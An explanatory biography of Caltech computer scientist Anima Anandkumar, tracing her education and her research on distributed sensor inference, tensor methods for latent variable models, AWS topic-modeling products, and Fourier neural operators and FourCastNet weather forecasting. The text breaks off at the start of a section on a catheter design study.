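# Anima Anandkumar: Career, Research and Current Work

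## Who is Anima Anandkumar, and how was she trained?

Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar is an Indian-American computer scientist and the Bren Professor of Computing and Mathematical Sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). She works on machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, and is known mostly for two bodies of work. The earlier uses tensors, arrays of numbers with any number of indices, to find hidden structure in data. The later is on neural operators, neural networks for predicting physical processes such as weather. She developed them with colleagues, and Caltech credits her with inventing them in its profile *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar*. She led AI research at the chipmaker Nvidia until 2023, and in August 2026 she and Benedikt Jenik publicly launched Accelerated Understanding, a company that builds AI models of physical processes.

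The dates below come from Anandkumar's CV as of March 2026. The biographies printed with her early papers add details about her student years, and the last line is more recent than the CV.

| Years | Degree or post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | B.Tech, electrical engineering | Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras |
| 2004–2009 | PhD, electrical and computer engineering | Cornell University |
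| 2008–2009 | Visiting student | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) |
| 2009–2010 | Postdoctoral associate | MIT |
| 2010–2016 | Assistant professor | University of California, Irvine |
| 2012 | Visiting researcher | Microsoft Research New England |
| 2016–2017 | Associate professor | University of California, Irvine |
| 2016–2018 | Principal scientist | Amazon Web Services |
| 2017– | Bren Professor | Caltech |
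| 2018–2022 | Director of AI research | Nvidia |
| 2022–2023 | Senior director of AI research | Nvidia |
| 2026– | Co-founder | Accelerated Understanding |

Some biographies differ from this account and say she still works at Nvidia. AcademicInfluence.com's page *Anima Anandkumar* listed it as her current job as late as January 2026, while Caltech and Blavatnik Awards' *Anima Anandkumar* both list it as a past one. Biographies also differ on Microsoft Research. The CV lists a single visit, in 2012, while some biographies give 2012 and 2014. UC Irvine's 2013 announcement, *Microsoft Research Names Anima Anandkumar a Faculty Fellow*, confirms that she had been there by then, but it can't show whether she returned later.

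### Mysore and Madras

Anandkumar grew up in Mysore, in southern India, where her parents, both engineers, ran a small factory that made automotive components. In the early 1990s they brought in computer numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a program. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Researcher Giving Her Field Its Bitter Medicine*, she recalled that her father would write a program on a green screen and it would then move the turret and tools. She did exercises from the machine manuals at home for fun. On ACM ByteCast (2023), a podcast from the Association for Computing Machinery, she said that this made her see programming as something physical rather than self-contained.

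The IITs admit students by a national entrance exam, and by her account a candidate had to finish in the top few hundred to be free to choose any subject. Mysore had little formal coaching for the exam, so she asked university professors for advice and prepared largely on her own initiative. She says this forced her to understand the concepts deeply, because the problems were not standard.

Anandkumar studied electrical engineering at IIT Madras, with a minor in theoretical computer science, and graduated in 2004. She kept choosing courses that used probability, which she had first encountered in high school after years of mathematics in which every question had one answer. One of these courses, statistical signal processing, covered how to extract information from noisy measurements and gave her most of what she needed for her doctorate.

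### Cornell: drawing a conclusion without collecting the data

In August 2004 she joined the group of Lang Tong, an electrical engineer at Cornell who was working on wireless sensor networks. In this setting, many cheap sensors with small batteries send data to a receiver, the "fusion center", which has to decide something from their readings, such as whether a chemical plant is running normally. The receiver needs only enough data to make that decision, so the research question was how little the sensors could send while keeping the decision as accurate as if they had sent everything.

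Sending every sensor's reading to a central receiver becomes impractical as the network grows, because each sensor has to spend more energy. Anandkumar, Yukich and colleagues (2008) calculated how fast that energy rises in *Energy Scaling Laws for Distributed Inference in Random Fusion Networks*. The power a radio needs rises with at least the square of the distance, and often faster. If it rises with the fourth power of distance, and a field of 100 sensors grows to 10,000 at the same density, transmitting straight to the receiver raises the average energy per sensor about 10,000-fold. Relaying raw readings from neighbor to neighbor still raises it tenfold, because each reading takes about ten times as many hops. No choice of route avoids this growth, so the sensors have to combine their information on the way.

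Type-based random access, the scheme at the center of her early papers with Tong, combines sensors' signals in the air. Suppose each of 1,000 thermometers in a plant rounds its reading to cold, normal, warm or hot.

1. The designer assigns one radio waveform to each level. The four waveforms are orthogonal, which means that a receiver can separate them even when they arrive together.
2. Each sensor flips a weighted coin to decide whether to transmit in the current time slot. For the moment, let all 1,000 transmit.
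3. Every transmitting sensor sends the waveform for its own level, at the same time as all the others. Two "warm" sensors send identical signals, and radio signals add, so the receiver gets one "warm" signal of twice the strength.
4. The receiver applies four filters, one per waveform. If 120 sensors read cold, 430 normal, 350 warm and 100 hot, the filters give 120, 430, 350 and 100 units, plus some noise.

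The receiver now has a histogram of the readings (statisticians call a normalized one a "type", hence the name), but no record of which sensor sent each reading. If the readings are independent and all sensors have the same probability of reporting a given level, the best test between "working normally" and "faulty" doesn't require that information. It multiplies each of the four counts by a fixed weight, the logarithm of how much more likely that level is in a faulty plant than in a normal one, and adds the results. A conventional system would give each sensor its own turn to transmit, while this one uses four waveforms in a single shared slot, whether there are 1,000 sensors or 10,000.

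In *Type-Based Random Access for Distributed Detection Over Multiaccess Fading Channels* (2007), Anandkumar and Tong credit the adding-up idea to Tong's earlier work with Gökhan Mergen and to Ke Liu and Akbar Sayeed, who developed it independently. Anandkumar and Tong added the coin flip, which provided a way to cope with fading.

A real radio channel causes fading, which changes a signal's strength and its phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle. When phases arrive at random, identical signals no longer reinforce each other, and on average they cancel. In the example, the 430 "normal" signals would add up to around 21 units (the square root of 430) and the 350 "warm" ones to around 19. Both totals also vary widely from slot to slot, so the receiver can hardly tell them apart. With a single slot and completely random phases, the chance of a wrong decision never falls to zero, however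 many sensors take part.

The remedy is to use the same energy with fewer sensors per slot and more slots. Over many slots, the receiver can use the variation in each filter's output, even though the average is useless, and the error then shrinks exponentially with the total number of transmissions. The average number of transmitters per slot has a best value, because noise overwhelms the signal if there are too few, and the extra transmitters mostly cancel each other if there are too many.

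The best number of sensors to have transmitting depends on the channel. A companion paper on estimation, *Distributed Estimation via Random Access* (2006), by Anandkumar, Tong and Swami, describes the channel by a "coherence index", the square of the fading coefficient's mean divided by its variance. The index is zero when phases are completely random and infinite when there is no fading. The paper uses a Gaussian approximation to derive a critical value of the index, above which every sensor should transmit at once and below which the network needs a sleeping schedule.

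Simulations in the 2007 paper gave type-based random access and taking turns the same energy. With completely random phases, type-based random access did better when the signal was weak and slightly worse when it was strong, since taking turns avoids collisions. With partly predictable phases, it did better in most conditions. Anandkumar and Tong acknowledged the scheme's main assumption, that the readings are independent and that it doesn't matter where they came from.

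Neighboring thermometers tend to have similar readings. The energy-scaling paper accounts for this with a graphical model, which represents a joint probability distribution as a network whose links show which variables depend directly on each other. Once you know the readings of a sensor's neighbors in that network, the other sensors' readings add no information about it. The quantity the receiver needs therefore splits into a sum of local terms, each involving only a small cluster of linked sensors. A cluster can exchange readings over short distances, compute its term, and pass a running total toward the receiver.

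For the correlation patterns the paper studies, the energy per sensor then levels off as the network grows, with no loss of accuracy. Finding the lowest-energy scheme is NP-hard (in practice, intractable for large networks). The paper's scheme uses at most twice the minimum energy when each reading depends only on the nearest neighbor's. Anandkumar and colleagues also give correlation patterns for which no scheme keeps the energy per sensor bounded.

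Both lines of work went into her 2009 thesis, *Scalable algorithms for distributed statistical inference*, which won that year's best thesis award from SIGMETRICS, the Association for Computing Machinery's group on computer performance. She had already received a student paper award in 2006 at ICASSP, the main signal-processing conference, where she and Tong presented *A Large Deviation Analysis of Detection Over Multi-Access Channels*. In 2008 the IEEE Signal Processing Society gave her its Young Author award for a paper with Tong in the journal that had published the 2007 article. As a student she also interned at IBM, where she worked on computer networks, and she held the company's Fran Allen PhD fellowship, awarded to one woman a year, for 2008–09.

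### MIT: finding variables that nobody measured

Anandkumar's work on correlated sensors led her to the more general question of how to model many variables that depend on each other. She has said that this question took her into graphical models and then "almost seamlessly into machine learning". In the fall of 2008, she moved to Alan Willsky's Stochastic Systems Group at MIT, which worked on such models, for the last year of her PhD. She stayed for a postdoctoral year.

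The main result of that stay concerns latent variable models, statistical models in which unobserved quantities explain the observed ones. In *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (2010), Myung Jin Choi, Vincent Tan, Anandkumar and Willsky give the example of a program that recognizes objects in photographs. Desks, monitors and computer mice tend to appear together because the photographs show offices, but "office" is not one of the objects the program detects. A latent tree is a graphical model without loops in which some variables, like "office", are hidden. Choi and colleagues asked how to recover the whole tree from data on the visible variables alone, including how many hidden variables there are and what each connects to. Searching directly for the best-fitting tree is again NP-hard.

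They start by calculating a visible variable's correlation with a hidden one from the correlations among visible variables. In a tree of Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, correlations multiply along the path. If three visible variables A, B and C are each connected directly to one hidden variable H, with correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, then A and B have a correlation of 0.40, A and C of 0.48, and B and C of 0.30. These three correlations can be measured without observing H. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.48 and dividing by 0.30 gives 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, the correlation between A and H.

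The paper takes logarithms, defining the distance between two variables as d = −log|ρ|, where ρ is their correlation. Products become sums, and distances add up along the tree like distances on a road map. This gives a test for siblings, variables at the tips of the tree that share a parent: the difference between their distances to any third variable is always the same, because the rest of the route is common to both. (The difference also has to be smaller than the distance between the two, or else one of them is the other's parent.)

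The first algorithm, recursive grouping, finds sets of siblings, adds a hidden parent where no visible variable is the parent, computes the new parent's distances, and repeats the process one level up. The second, CLGrouping, uses a method known since 1968 to build the best tree containing only visible variables, then looks for hidden variables one neighborhood at a time.

Given enough data, both algorithms are guaranteed to recover the right tree, provided that each hidden variable has at least three links and that linked variables are neither independent nor perfect copies of each other. For shallow trees, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of visible variables. In simulations with 80 visible and 2 hidden variables, recursive grouping found the exact tree from 1,000 samples in all 200 runs. On a long chain with 78 hidden variables, recursive grouping took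 about ten seconds a run on average, and CLGrouping took a tenth of a second.

Real data doesn't necessarily come from a tree. The group tested its methods on monthly stock returns of 84 large American companies from 1990 to 2007. The best version of CLGrouping introduced 29 hidden variables and fitted the data clearly better than a tree with none. Many of these variables seemed to correspond to industries, although the program had no information about what the companies did. One connected Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile, and another connected Microsoft, Apple and IBM. Recursive grouping on its own, however, fitted worse than the tree with no hidden variables.

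Choi and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2011, some months after Anandkumar joined UC Irvine. For general discrete variables, such as the words in a document, statistics on pairs of variables are enough to find the shape of the tree but not, in general, its probabilities. Choi and colleagues estimated those with an older trial-and-improvement method that can get stuck on a poor answer. This gap matters for Anandkumar's work at Irvine, where her tensor methods would use statistics on three variables at a time.

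## What did she work on at UC Irvine and Amazon?

Anandkumar started at UC Irvine in August 2010 and became an associate professor there in 2016. Her first prize as a faculty member was the 2011 SIGMETRICS best paper award, which she shared with Avinatan Hassidim and Jonathan Kelner for *Topology Discovery of Sparse Random Graphs with Few Participants*. The paper is about working out a network's structure when only a few of its nodes take part in the measurements.

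Her best-known research at Irvine was on how to estimate the probabilities in a model with hidden variables, with some assurance that the answer is right. The work on latent trees had left this problem open. The usual method, which Choi and colleagues had used for their trees, is expectation-maximization (EM). It starts with a guess at the probabilities, uses them to estimate the hidden variables, uses those estimates to improve the probabilities, and repeats these two steps. EM can get stuck, and it can be slow.

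In 2012, Anandkumar, Rong Ge, Daniel Hsu, Sham Kakade and Matus Telgarsky described an alternative in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2014. They did part of the work at Microsoft Research New England, where Hsu was a postdoc and Anandkumar, Ge and Telgarsky were visitors.

### Counting words in threes

The method is easiest to explain through topic modeling, in which a program finds the topics in a set of unlabeled documents. In the simplest version, each document has a single topic, and its words are drawn independently from that topic's vocabulary. Topic i has a share wᵢ of the documents and a list μᵢ of word probabilities, and the program has to estimate both from the documents.

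It can, however, count how often each pair of words occurs together in a document, which gives a matrix M₂, and how often each triple does, which gives a tensor M₃. If the model is right and there are enough documents, then

M₂ = Σ wᵢ μᵢ⊗μᵢ

M₃ = Σ wᵢ μᵢ⊗μᵢ⊗μᵢ

where μ⊗μ is the table of all products of two entries of μ, and μ⊗μ⊗μ is the same for three. Suppose half the documents are about fruit and half about companies. "Apple" makes up 4% of the words in the fruit documents and 2% in the others, while "banana" makes up 3% and 0%. The apple–banana entry of M₂ is then 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0, or 0.0006. The program has to work backwards from such numbers to the shares and the word lists.

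On ACM ByteCast, Anandkumar explained the benefit of triples using a tweet as an example. If the tweet contains "apple", it could be about a fruit or a company. Adding "orange" doesn't settle it, since Orange is also a company, but adding "banana" does. This is a good intuition for why more words help, but the mathematical reason is a bit different. Many different sets of topics produce exactly the same M₂, so even a perfect count of pairs wouldn't be enough to identify the topics.

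This is easier to see after "whitening" the data, as the algorithm does. Whitening means finding a matrix W that turns M₂ into the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere (WᵀM₂W = I). Applying the same transformation to the topics and multiplying each by √wᵢ makes them perpendicular, with length one. For example, two topics with equal shares might become (1, 0) and (0, 1).

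The whitened pair matrix is (1, 0)⊗(1, 0) + (0, 1)⊗(0, 1), which is the identity. But any other two perpendicular directions of length one also give the identity. For (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), the top-left entry is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and the off-diagonal entries are 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. With triples, the top-left entry is a sum of cubes instead of squares, which is 1 for the true directions and 0.512 + 0.216 = 0.728 for the rotated ones (leaving out a factor of √2 that both share), so the tensor rules out the rotated ones.

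The algorithm finds the true directions by tensor power iteration. It multiplies the tensor by its current guess twice, which leaves a new vector, and rescales that vector to length one. In this example, that amounts to squaring each coordinate and rescaling:

| Step | Guess | Smaller coordinate ÷ larger |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.75 |
| 1 | (0.87, 0.49) | 0.56 |
| 2 | (0.95, 0.30) | 0.32 |
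| 3 | (0.995, 0.10) | 0.10 |
| 4 | (1.00, 0.01) | 0.01 |

The guess quickly approaches (1, 0) because the ratio in the last column squares at every step. A guess that started closer to (0, 1) would approach (0, 1) instead. By contrast, multiplying (0.8, 0.6) by the pair matrix leaves it unchanged.

The rest of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Run the iteration from many random starting points and keep the best result.
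2. Subtract that component from the tensor, and repeat until all k topics are out.
3. Undo the whitening to get each topic's word probabilities. The component's strength in the tensor is 1/√wᵢ, which also gives the topic's share of the documents. In the example the strength is √2, so the share is one half.

Whitening also makes the computation feasible. *Large Scale Cloud Deployment of Spectral Topic Modeling* (Swierczewski, Bodapati and colleagues, 2019) considers a collection of *New York Times* articles with a vocabulary of 102,660 words. The full tensor of triples would take about 4 million gigabytes of memory. Whitening reduces each dimension of the tensor from the number of words to the number of topics, so 100 topics need only a million entries. The program can compute this small tensor directly from the word counts, without building the large one.

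The same approach works for several other latent variable models, including mixtures of bell curves and hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes over time. It also works for latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a popular topic model that lets each document mix several topics. In LDA the raw counts don't have the right form, so the algorithm first subtracts some correction terms. This requires one number in advance that describes how mixed the documents tend to be.

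### What the guarantee requires

If the counts are exact, the algorithm reaches a true topic from almost every starting point under two conditions. Every topic must have some share of the documents, and the topics' word lists must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. EM has no comparable guarantee, and finding the best-fitting topic model is NP-hard in general. The tensor method avoids that problem by matching the counts and requiring the topics to be distinct enough.

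Real counts contain errors because they come from a limited number of documents. Anandkumar and colleagues proved that the method still works if the error in the whitened tensor is below a threshold that shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Finding more topics therefore takes more accurate counts, and hence more documents. Below the threshold, the error in each recovered topic direction is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the tensor, divided by that topic's strength. They also proved that errors don't accumulate as the method subtracts one imperfect component after another. For large k, the number of random starts needed per topic grows only a little faster than k.

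A noisy symmetric matrix always has an exact decomposition into perpendicular components, but a noisy tensor may not, and the method's iteration can then oscillate instead of settling. More data makes the oscillations smaller. The method is also fairly slow when there are many topics, since extracting them all takes a little over k⁵ operations for a general tensor. Flattening the tensor into a matrix and using standard matrix methods takes about k⁴, but this fails when two components have equal strength, as in the example above.

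Another problem is that real documents don't follow the model exactly. Anandkumar and her co-authors still reported "very reasonable" topic results after about a dozen iterations, but they expected robustness to matter more in other applications.

The method as described can't handle more components than dimensions. Three directions in a plane are never linearly independent, so no whitening can make them perpendicular. Topic models rarely have this problem, because there are far more words than topics. But it arises when, for example, someone wants to separate five voices recorded by three microphones. *Sample Complexity Analysis for Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods* (2014) used a different decomposition algorithm for such cases and worked out how much data the algorithm needs. Anandkumar, Ge and Majid Janzamin published a related paper at the Conference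 on Learning Theory in 2015.

### How much of this was new?

The host of ByteCast told Anandkumar that people often refer to her as the inventor of tensor algorithms for large data sets. She and her coauthors claimed less in the 2014 paper, writing that much of the structure was already implicit in earlier work and that they were making it explicit in a single framework. They took the power iteration from a 2000 paper by Lieven De Lathauwer and colleagues. Joseph Chang had used tables of pairs and triples to estimate Markov models in 1996, with an algebraic procedure that Robert Jennrich devised and Richard Harshman reported in 1970. The two formulas above come from a 2012 paper by Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade. The 2014 paper mainly added the common framework and the analysis of what happens when the tensor is noisy.

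Anandkumar told Quanta Magazine that after devising the method, her group searched the literature and found a 1927 psychometrics paper that proposed such operations for analyzing different forms of intelligence. She seems to have conflated two papers. The 1927 paper cited in this literature is Frank Hitchcock's, which describes writing a tensor as a sum of products and appeared in a journal of mathematics and physics. The 2014 paper dates the use of tensors in psychometrics to Raymond Cattell in 1944. She said the long gap arose because earlier researchers had neither the computers nor enough data to work with triples.

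### Students, prizes and the arrival of deep learning

Anandkumar's group also worked on making the method fast. Furong Huang, one of her graduate students, led a paper on tensor methods that process data as it arrives, and won an industry impact award from the conference MLConf. With Yining Wang, Hsiao-Yu Tung and Alexander Smola, Anandkumar developed a way to randomly compress tensors before decomposing them. Kamyar Azizzadenesheli worked with her to apply the same ideas to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and later became one of her main collaborators on neural operators.

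In the University of California, Irvine's *Final Report* (2018) to the US Army, Anandkumar wrote that tensor algorithms learned latent variable models more accurately and over a hundred times faster than earlier techniques such as variational inference, a relative of EM.

The Army grant, which she received in 2013, was one of her several awards for young researchers. That year she also received the National Science Foundation's CAREER award and a Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowship, one of seven awarded worldwide. She received a Sloan Research Fellowship in 2014 and the Air Force's Young Investigator award in 2015.

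By then, neural networks were becoming dominant in machine learning. Programmers usually train a neural network by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce its error, and like EM, this process can in principle get stuck. In 2015 Janzamin, Hanie Sedghi and Anandkumar proposed estimating the weights with tensor decomposition instead, and proved that the resulting error would be low. The proof assumes that a network of the chosen kind can approximate the target well. The method also has to estimate how the probability of an input changes as the input varies, which is hard for inputs such as photographs.

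This didn't replace the usual training method, which turned out to work very well on large networks despite having no such guarantee. Anandkumar came to accept this, and said on ByteCast in 2023 that researchers can't analyze some parts of deep learning rigorously, "but that doesn't mean they don't work". She also said that she considers careful experiments as strong as theory.

Anandkumar also discussed building tensor operations into neural networks in the TWIML AI Podcast episode *Tensor Operations for Machine Learning with Anima Anandkumar* (2018). She helped develop TensorLy, a Python library for tensor methods started by Jean Kossaifi and colleagues. She later used the topic models in her work with Mike Alvarez of Caltech, who studies conversations on social media.

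### Amazon Web Services

Anandkumar joined Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in November 2016 while on leave from Irvine. According to *In the Research Spotlight*, a 2017 profile on the AWS blog, her title was Principal Scientist on Deep Learning, and she wanted to narrow the gap between a prototype and a working product. She had already started her Caltech chair when she left AWS in 2018.

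The profile mostly describes what she planned to do for MXNet, an open-source framework for building and training neural networks. She wanted to add functions to it, including ones for processing text and images together. She also spoke for the company at conferences, for example about using MXNet to train one network on many machines. Some of her research from this time also dealt with training on many machines. In signSGD, which she developed with Jeremy Bernstein, Yu-Xiang Wang and Azizzadenesheli, each machine sends the others only the direction in which to adjust each weight, not the size of the adjustment. This greatly reduces the data they exchange.

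Her tensor work is better documented. Swierczewski and colleagues, an AWS team that included Anandkumar, turned the topic-modeling method into a product for SageMaker, Amazon's platform for training and running machine-learning models. They also added two tensor operations to MXNet and improved one of TensorLy's algorithms. Much of the effort was ordinary engineering. For instance, rearranging the data in memory made one central step ten times faster but doubled the storage needed.

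The team compared the product with MALLET, a popular free program for topic modeling, on the same type of machine. The product finished about seven times faster on 300,000 *New York Times* articles and two and a half times faster on a million medical abstracts, with topics of about the same quality. The paper's abstract says at least ten times faster, which these measurements don't support. The advantage was larger for the newspaper articles partly because they are longer. MALLET's method goes through each document word by word, while the tensor method needs only the word counts.

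The SageMaker version uses alternating least squares instead of the power iteration from the 2014 paper. This method treats the three directions of the tensor as separate unknowns and repeatedly solves for each in turn while holding the other two fixed. Swierczewski and colleagues acknowledged that this procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best answer, so the program runs it several times and keeps the result that fits best. AWS's *How LDA Works*, part of the SageMaker documentation, lists "theoretical guarantees on results" as an advantage over EM, but the guarantee for the power iteration doesn't automatically apply to alternating least squares.

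Anandkumar reported to the Army that the tensor algorithm also became part of Comprehend, Amazon's service for analyzing text. AWS's *Topic modeling* confirms that Comprehend uses the LDA model, but not necessarily her algorithm for fitting it.

Other profiles give her a larger role. The speakers' agency Leigh Bureau calls her "head of research and development" at AWS and associates her with its tools for chatbots and for recognizing images and faces. AWS's own profile lists her as a principal scientist and mentions those products only as things the company had released while expanding its AI team. It doesn't credit her with the face recognition service, whose sale to police she later opposed.

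Neural networks have since begun to replace both topic-modeling products. The SageMaker version trains only on the ordinary processors of a single machine, and AWS says its neural topic model, which can run on several graphics chips at once, scales better. AWS closed Comprehend's topic modeling to new customers on April 30, 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* (AWS, 2026) suggests that anyone looking for an alternative use a language model to identify topics.

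## What did she and her colleagues build at Caltech and Nvidia?

From 2018 to 2023, Anandkumar led AI research at Nvidia's lab in Santa Clara while holding her chair at Caltech. Most AI developers train neural networks on Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs).

At Caltech, she and Yisong Yue, a fellow machine learning researcher, led AI4Science, an initiative that brings AI researchers together with scientists and engineers from other fields. Her papers with Yue include work on helping drones land (2019) and fly in strong winds (2022), both with Soon-Jo Chung. Her best-known work from these years, on neural operators, began at Caltech, and she later developed it with colleagues there and at Nvidia.

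### Why an ordinary network is tied to one grid

Partial differential equations (PDEs) describe weather and the flow of air around a wing by relating a quantity's rates of change in space and time. Engineers can rarely solve these equations exactly, so they use numerical solvers, conventional programs that compute an approximate solution step by step on a grid. A finer grid makes the answer more accurate but slows the computation.

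A neural network can learn from examples to imitate a solver and then give its answer in a single pass, but an ordinary network learns to do this for one particular grid. The usual networks for images slide a small filter across the picture. A filter three cells wide covers about 5% of the width of a 64 × 64 grid but only about 1% of the width of a 256 × 256 grid, so the same learned weights apply to a different physical distance on each grid.

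*Neural Operators for Accelerating Scientific Simulations and Design* (Azizzadenesheli, Kovachki and colleagues, 2023), a review by Anandkumar's group, shows that for water flowing underground, the error of a standard image network grew as the grid became finer, even when the network was trained separately for each grid. Interpolating from a coarse prediction to a finer grid doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't recover small eddies that the coarse grid missed.

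### Learning a map between functions

An operator is a rule that turns one function into another, such as today's temperature across Europe into tomorrow's. A neural operator learns such a rule from examples. It treats its input as a function with a value at every point, and the grid as just one way of sampling that function. Anandkumar pointed out in Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems* that weather also happens between the places where instruments measure it.

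Each layer computes its output at a point x as a weighted total over the whole input:

∫ κ(x, y) a(y) dy ≈ Σ κ(x, yᵢ) a(yᵢ) Δyᵢ

Here a is the input function, and the network learns κ, which describes how strongly the input at y affects the output at x. On a grid, the integral becomes a sum that multiplies each term by Δyᵢ, the size of the grid cell, a factor that ordinary layers lack. Twice as many points give twice as many terms of half the size, so the total barely changes. The same trained neural operator can therefore run on a coarse or fine grid, and its answers converge as the grid gets finer.

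### What a Fourier layer does

Computing that sum directly is slow because every point can affect every other, so a grid of n points needs about n² multiplications. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020) found a faster way in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. They assumed that κ depends only on the relative position of two points. Under that assumption, describing the input as a sum of waves turns the integral into a separate multiplication for each frequency. Converting to waves and back with the fast Fourier transform takes about n log n operations.

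Heat spreading around a metal ring is a simple example. Suppose the temperature at angle θ is 20 + 6 cos θ + 2 cos 3θ. The wave with three peaks decays nine times as fast as the wave with one. By the time the single-peak wave has halved, the three-peak wave has shrunk by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, so the temperature is close to 20 + 3 cos θ. A network that has learned the multipliers 1 for the constant term, 1/2 for the single-peak wave and 1/512 for the three-peak wave can solve this problem for any starting mix of them. The multipliers don't depend on the number of thermometers on the ring.

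Fluids are harder because their waves interact, so a Fourier neural operator (FNO) uses several layers with a nonlinear step in each. A layer starts with a function vₜ, which has several numbers ("channels") at each point, and does the following:

1. Transform vₜ into waves (F).
2. Keep the lowest frequencies, 12 in each direction in the two-dimensional tests, and drop the rest.
3. Multiply these by learned weights (R), which also mix the channels.
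4. Transform the result back into values at points (F⁻¹).
5. Add a local term, W vₜ(x), which depends only on the values at that point.
6. Apply a simple nonlinear function (σ), such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

As a formula, this is

vₜ₊₁(x) = σ( W vₜ(x) + F⁻¹(R · F(vₜ))(x) )

Li and colleagues used four such layers, with a small network before them to create the channels and another after them to produce the answer. According to *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025), one advantage over image networks is that each wave spans the whole domain. Distant points can therefore affect each other within one layer, whereas an image network needs many layers.

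An FNO can still produce fine detail after dropping the high frequencies because its nonlinear step creates new ones. Squaring cos θ, for example, gives ½ + ½ cos 2θ, which has twice the frequency. In one fluid test, cutting the true solution down to 20 frequencies left an error of around 2%, while an FNO that kept only 12 in its layers had an error within 1%. The local term helps at the edges of the domain, where real flows, unlike waves, don't repeat.

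### The fluid-flow test

The paper's hardest test used the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. A conventional solver generated the training examples. From the fluid's swirling motion up to time 10, the FNO predicted the later motion. Li and colleagues used shorter forecasts at lower viscosities because the flow is more turbulent.

| Viscosity | Training examples | Error of best FNO | Error of best other network |
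|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 15.6% | 19.8% |

On a 256 × 256 grid, the FNO took 0.005 seconds and the solver 2.2 seconds, both on a GPU. Li and colleagues then used each to work backwards from scattered, noisy measurements to the fluid's starting state. This took 30,000 simulations, which the FNO finished in two and a half minutes and the solver in a little over 18 hours. Generating the data and training the FNO had taken another 12 hours, so it saved only about a third of the time on one such problem, but would save more if the trained model were reused on others.

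They also trained an FNO on a 64 × 64 grid and ran it on a 256 × 256 grid without retraining. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues later cautioned that its error on the fine detail can't be close to zero, because the training data contained no such detail. One remedy is the physics-informed neural operator, which is also penalized during training for predictions that violate the PDE. This penalty can be applied on a finer grid than the training data's.

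### Forecasting the weather

*FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) applied a version of the FNO to the global atmosphere. The team included researchers from Nvidia, Caltech and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and Anandkumar was the last-named author. They trained FourCastNet on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979 that combines observations with a numerical model.

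FourCastNet divides the globe into a grid of 0.25 degrees, or roughly 30 km at the equator, while the best earlier AI model used 2 degrees. FourCastNet takes 20 variables, such as wind, temperature and humidity, predicts them six hours ahead, and uses that prediction as its next input. A second network estimates rain and snow. Pathak and colleagues trained the system on the years 1979–2015 and tested it on 2018.

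They compared FourCastNet with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), one of the best conventional models. FourCastNet was more accurate for up to about two days on some important variables, including precipitation and wind. It was about as accurate up to three days and less accurate after that. It also underestimated the heaviest precipitation by about 35% on their measure, compared with about 15% for the IFS. In a test on Hurricane Michael, it followed the storm's path but underestimated the sudden drop in pressure.

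The claim that FourCastNet is 45,000 times faster than the IFS is based on node-seconds, the number of computers multiplied by the running time in seconds. Pathak and colleagues estimated from published figures that the IFS would need 984,000 node-seconds to produce 100 slightly different 24-hour forecasts on an 18 km grid. FourCastNet needed 7 for the same task on its 30 km grid. From this they extrapolated that an 18 km version, which they hadn't trained, would need 22. Dividing 984,000 by 22 gives about 45,000.

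An IFS node had two ordinary processors, however, while FourCastNet's had four GPUs. The IFS also computes at least ten times as many variables, and Pathak and colleagues acknowledged that it is generally more accurate. Energy use is probably a better comparison for such different machines, and they estimated that the 18 km version would use about 12,000 times less than the IFS. A second paper, *FourCastNet* (Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022), reported a speed-up of 80,000 times and training in 67 minutes on 3,072 GPUs. The paper won the best paper award at a scientific computing conference in 2023.

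Other AI weather models soon overtook FourCastNet. *Diffusion Precipitation Generation with Medium-range Weather Forecasting* (2026) credits Huawei's Pangu-Weather as the first AI model to beat conventional forecasts on accuracy. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) picks Pangu-Weather, Google's GraphCast and FuXi as three leading models, and none of them is a neural operator.

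The second version of FourCastNet replaced flat waves with spherical harmonics, their equivalent on a sphere. Latent Space, a technology publication that interviewed Anandkumar, explains that this keeps forecasts stable for months instead of days. The ECMWF ran it experimentally alongside its conventional forecasts in 2023, and *TCBench* (2026) uses it as a baseline for predicting tropical cyclones.

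The third version, described in *FourCastNet 3* (2025), is more accurate than leading conventional ensembles (sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points) and about as good as the best AI models of the time. It is also 8 to 60 times faster than these methods, a much smaller speedup than 45,000 times. As of September 2026, the strongest competition seems to come from Google and the ECMWF. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) treats Google's WeatherNext 2 as the previous state of the art and calls the ECMWF's AI ensemble another strong model.

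### The catheter study

Neural operators can also help with design. A user can compute how a small change in the input would affect the output, and use that to improve a shape step by step. Most numerical solvers don't provide this information, so designers have to run them many times.

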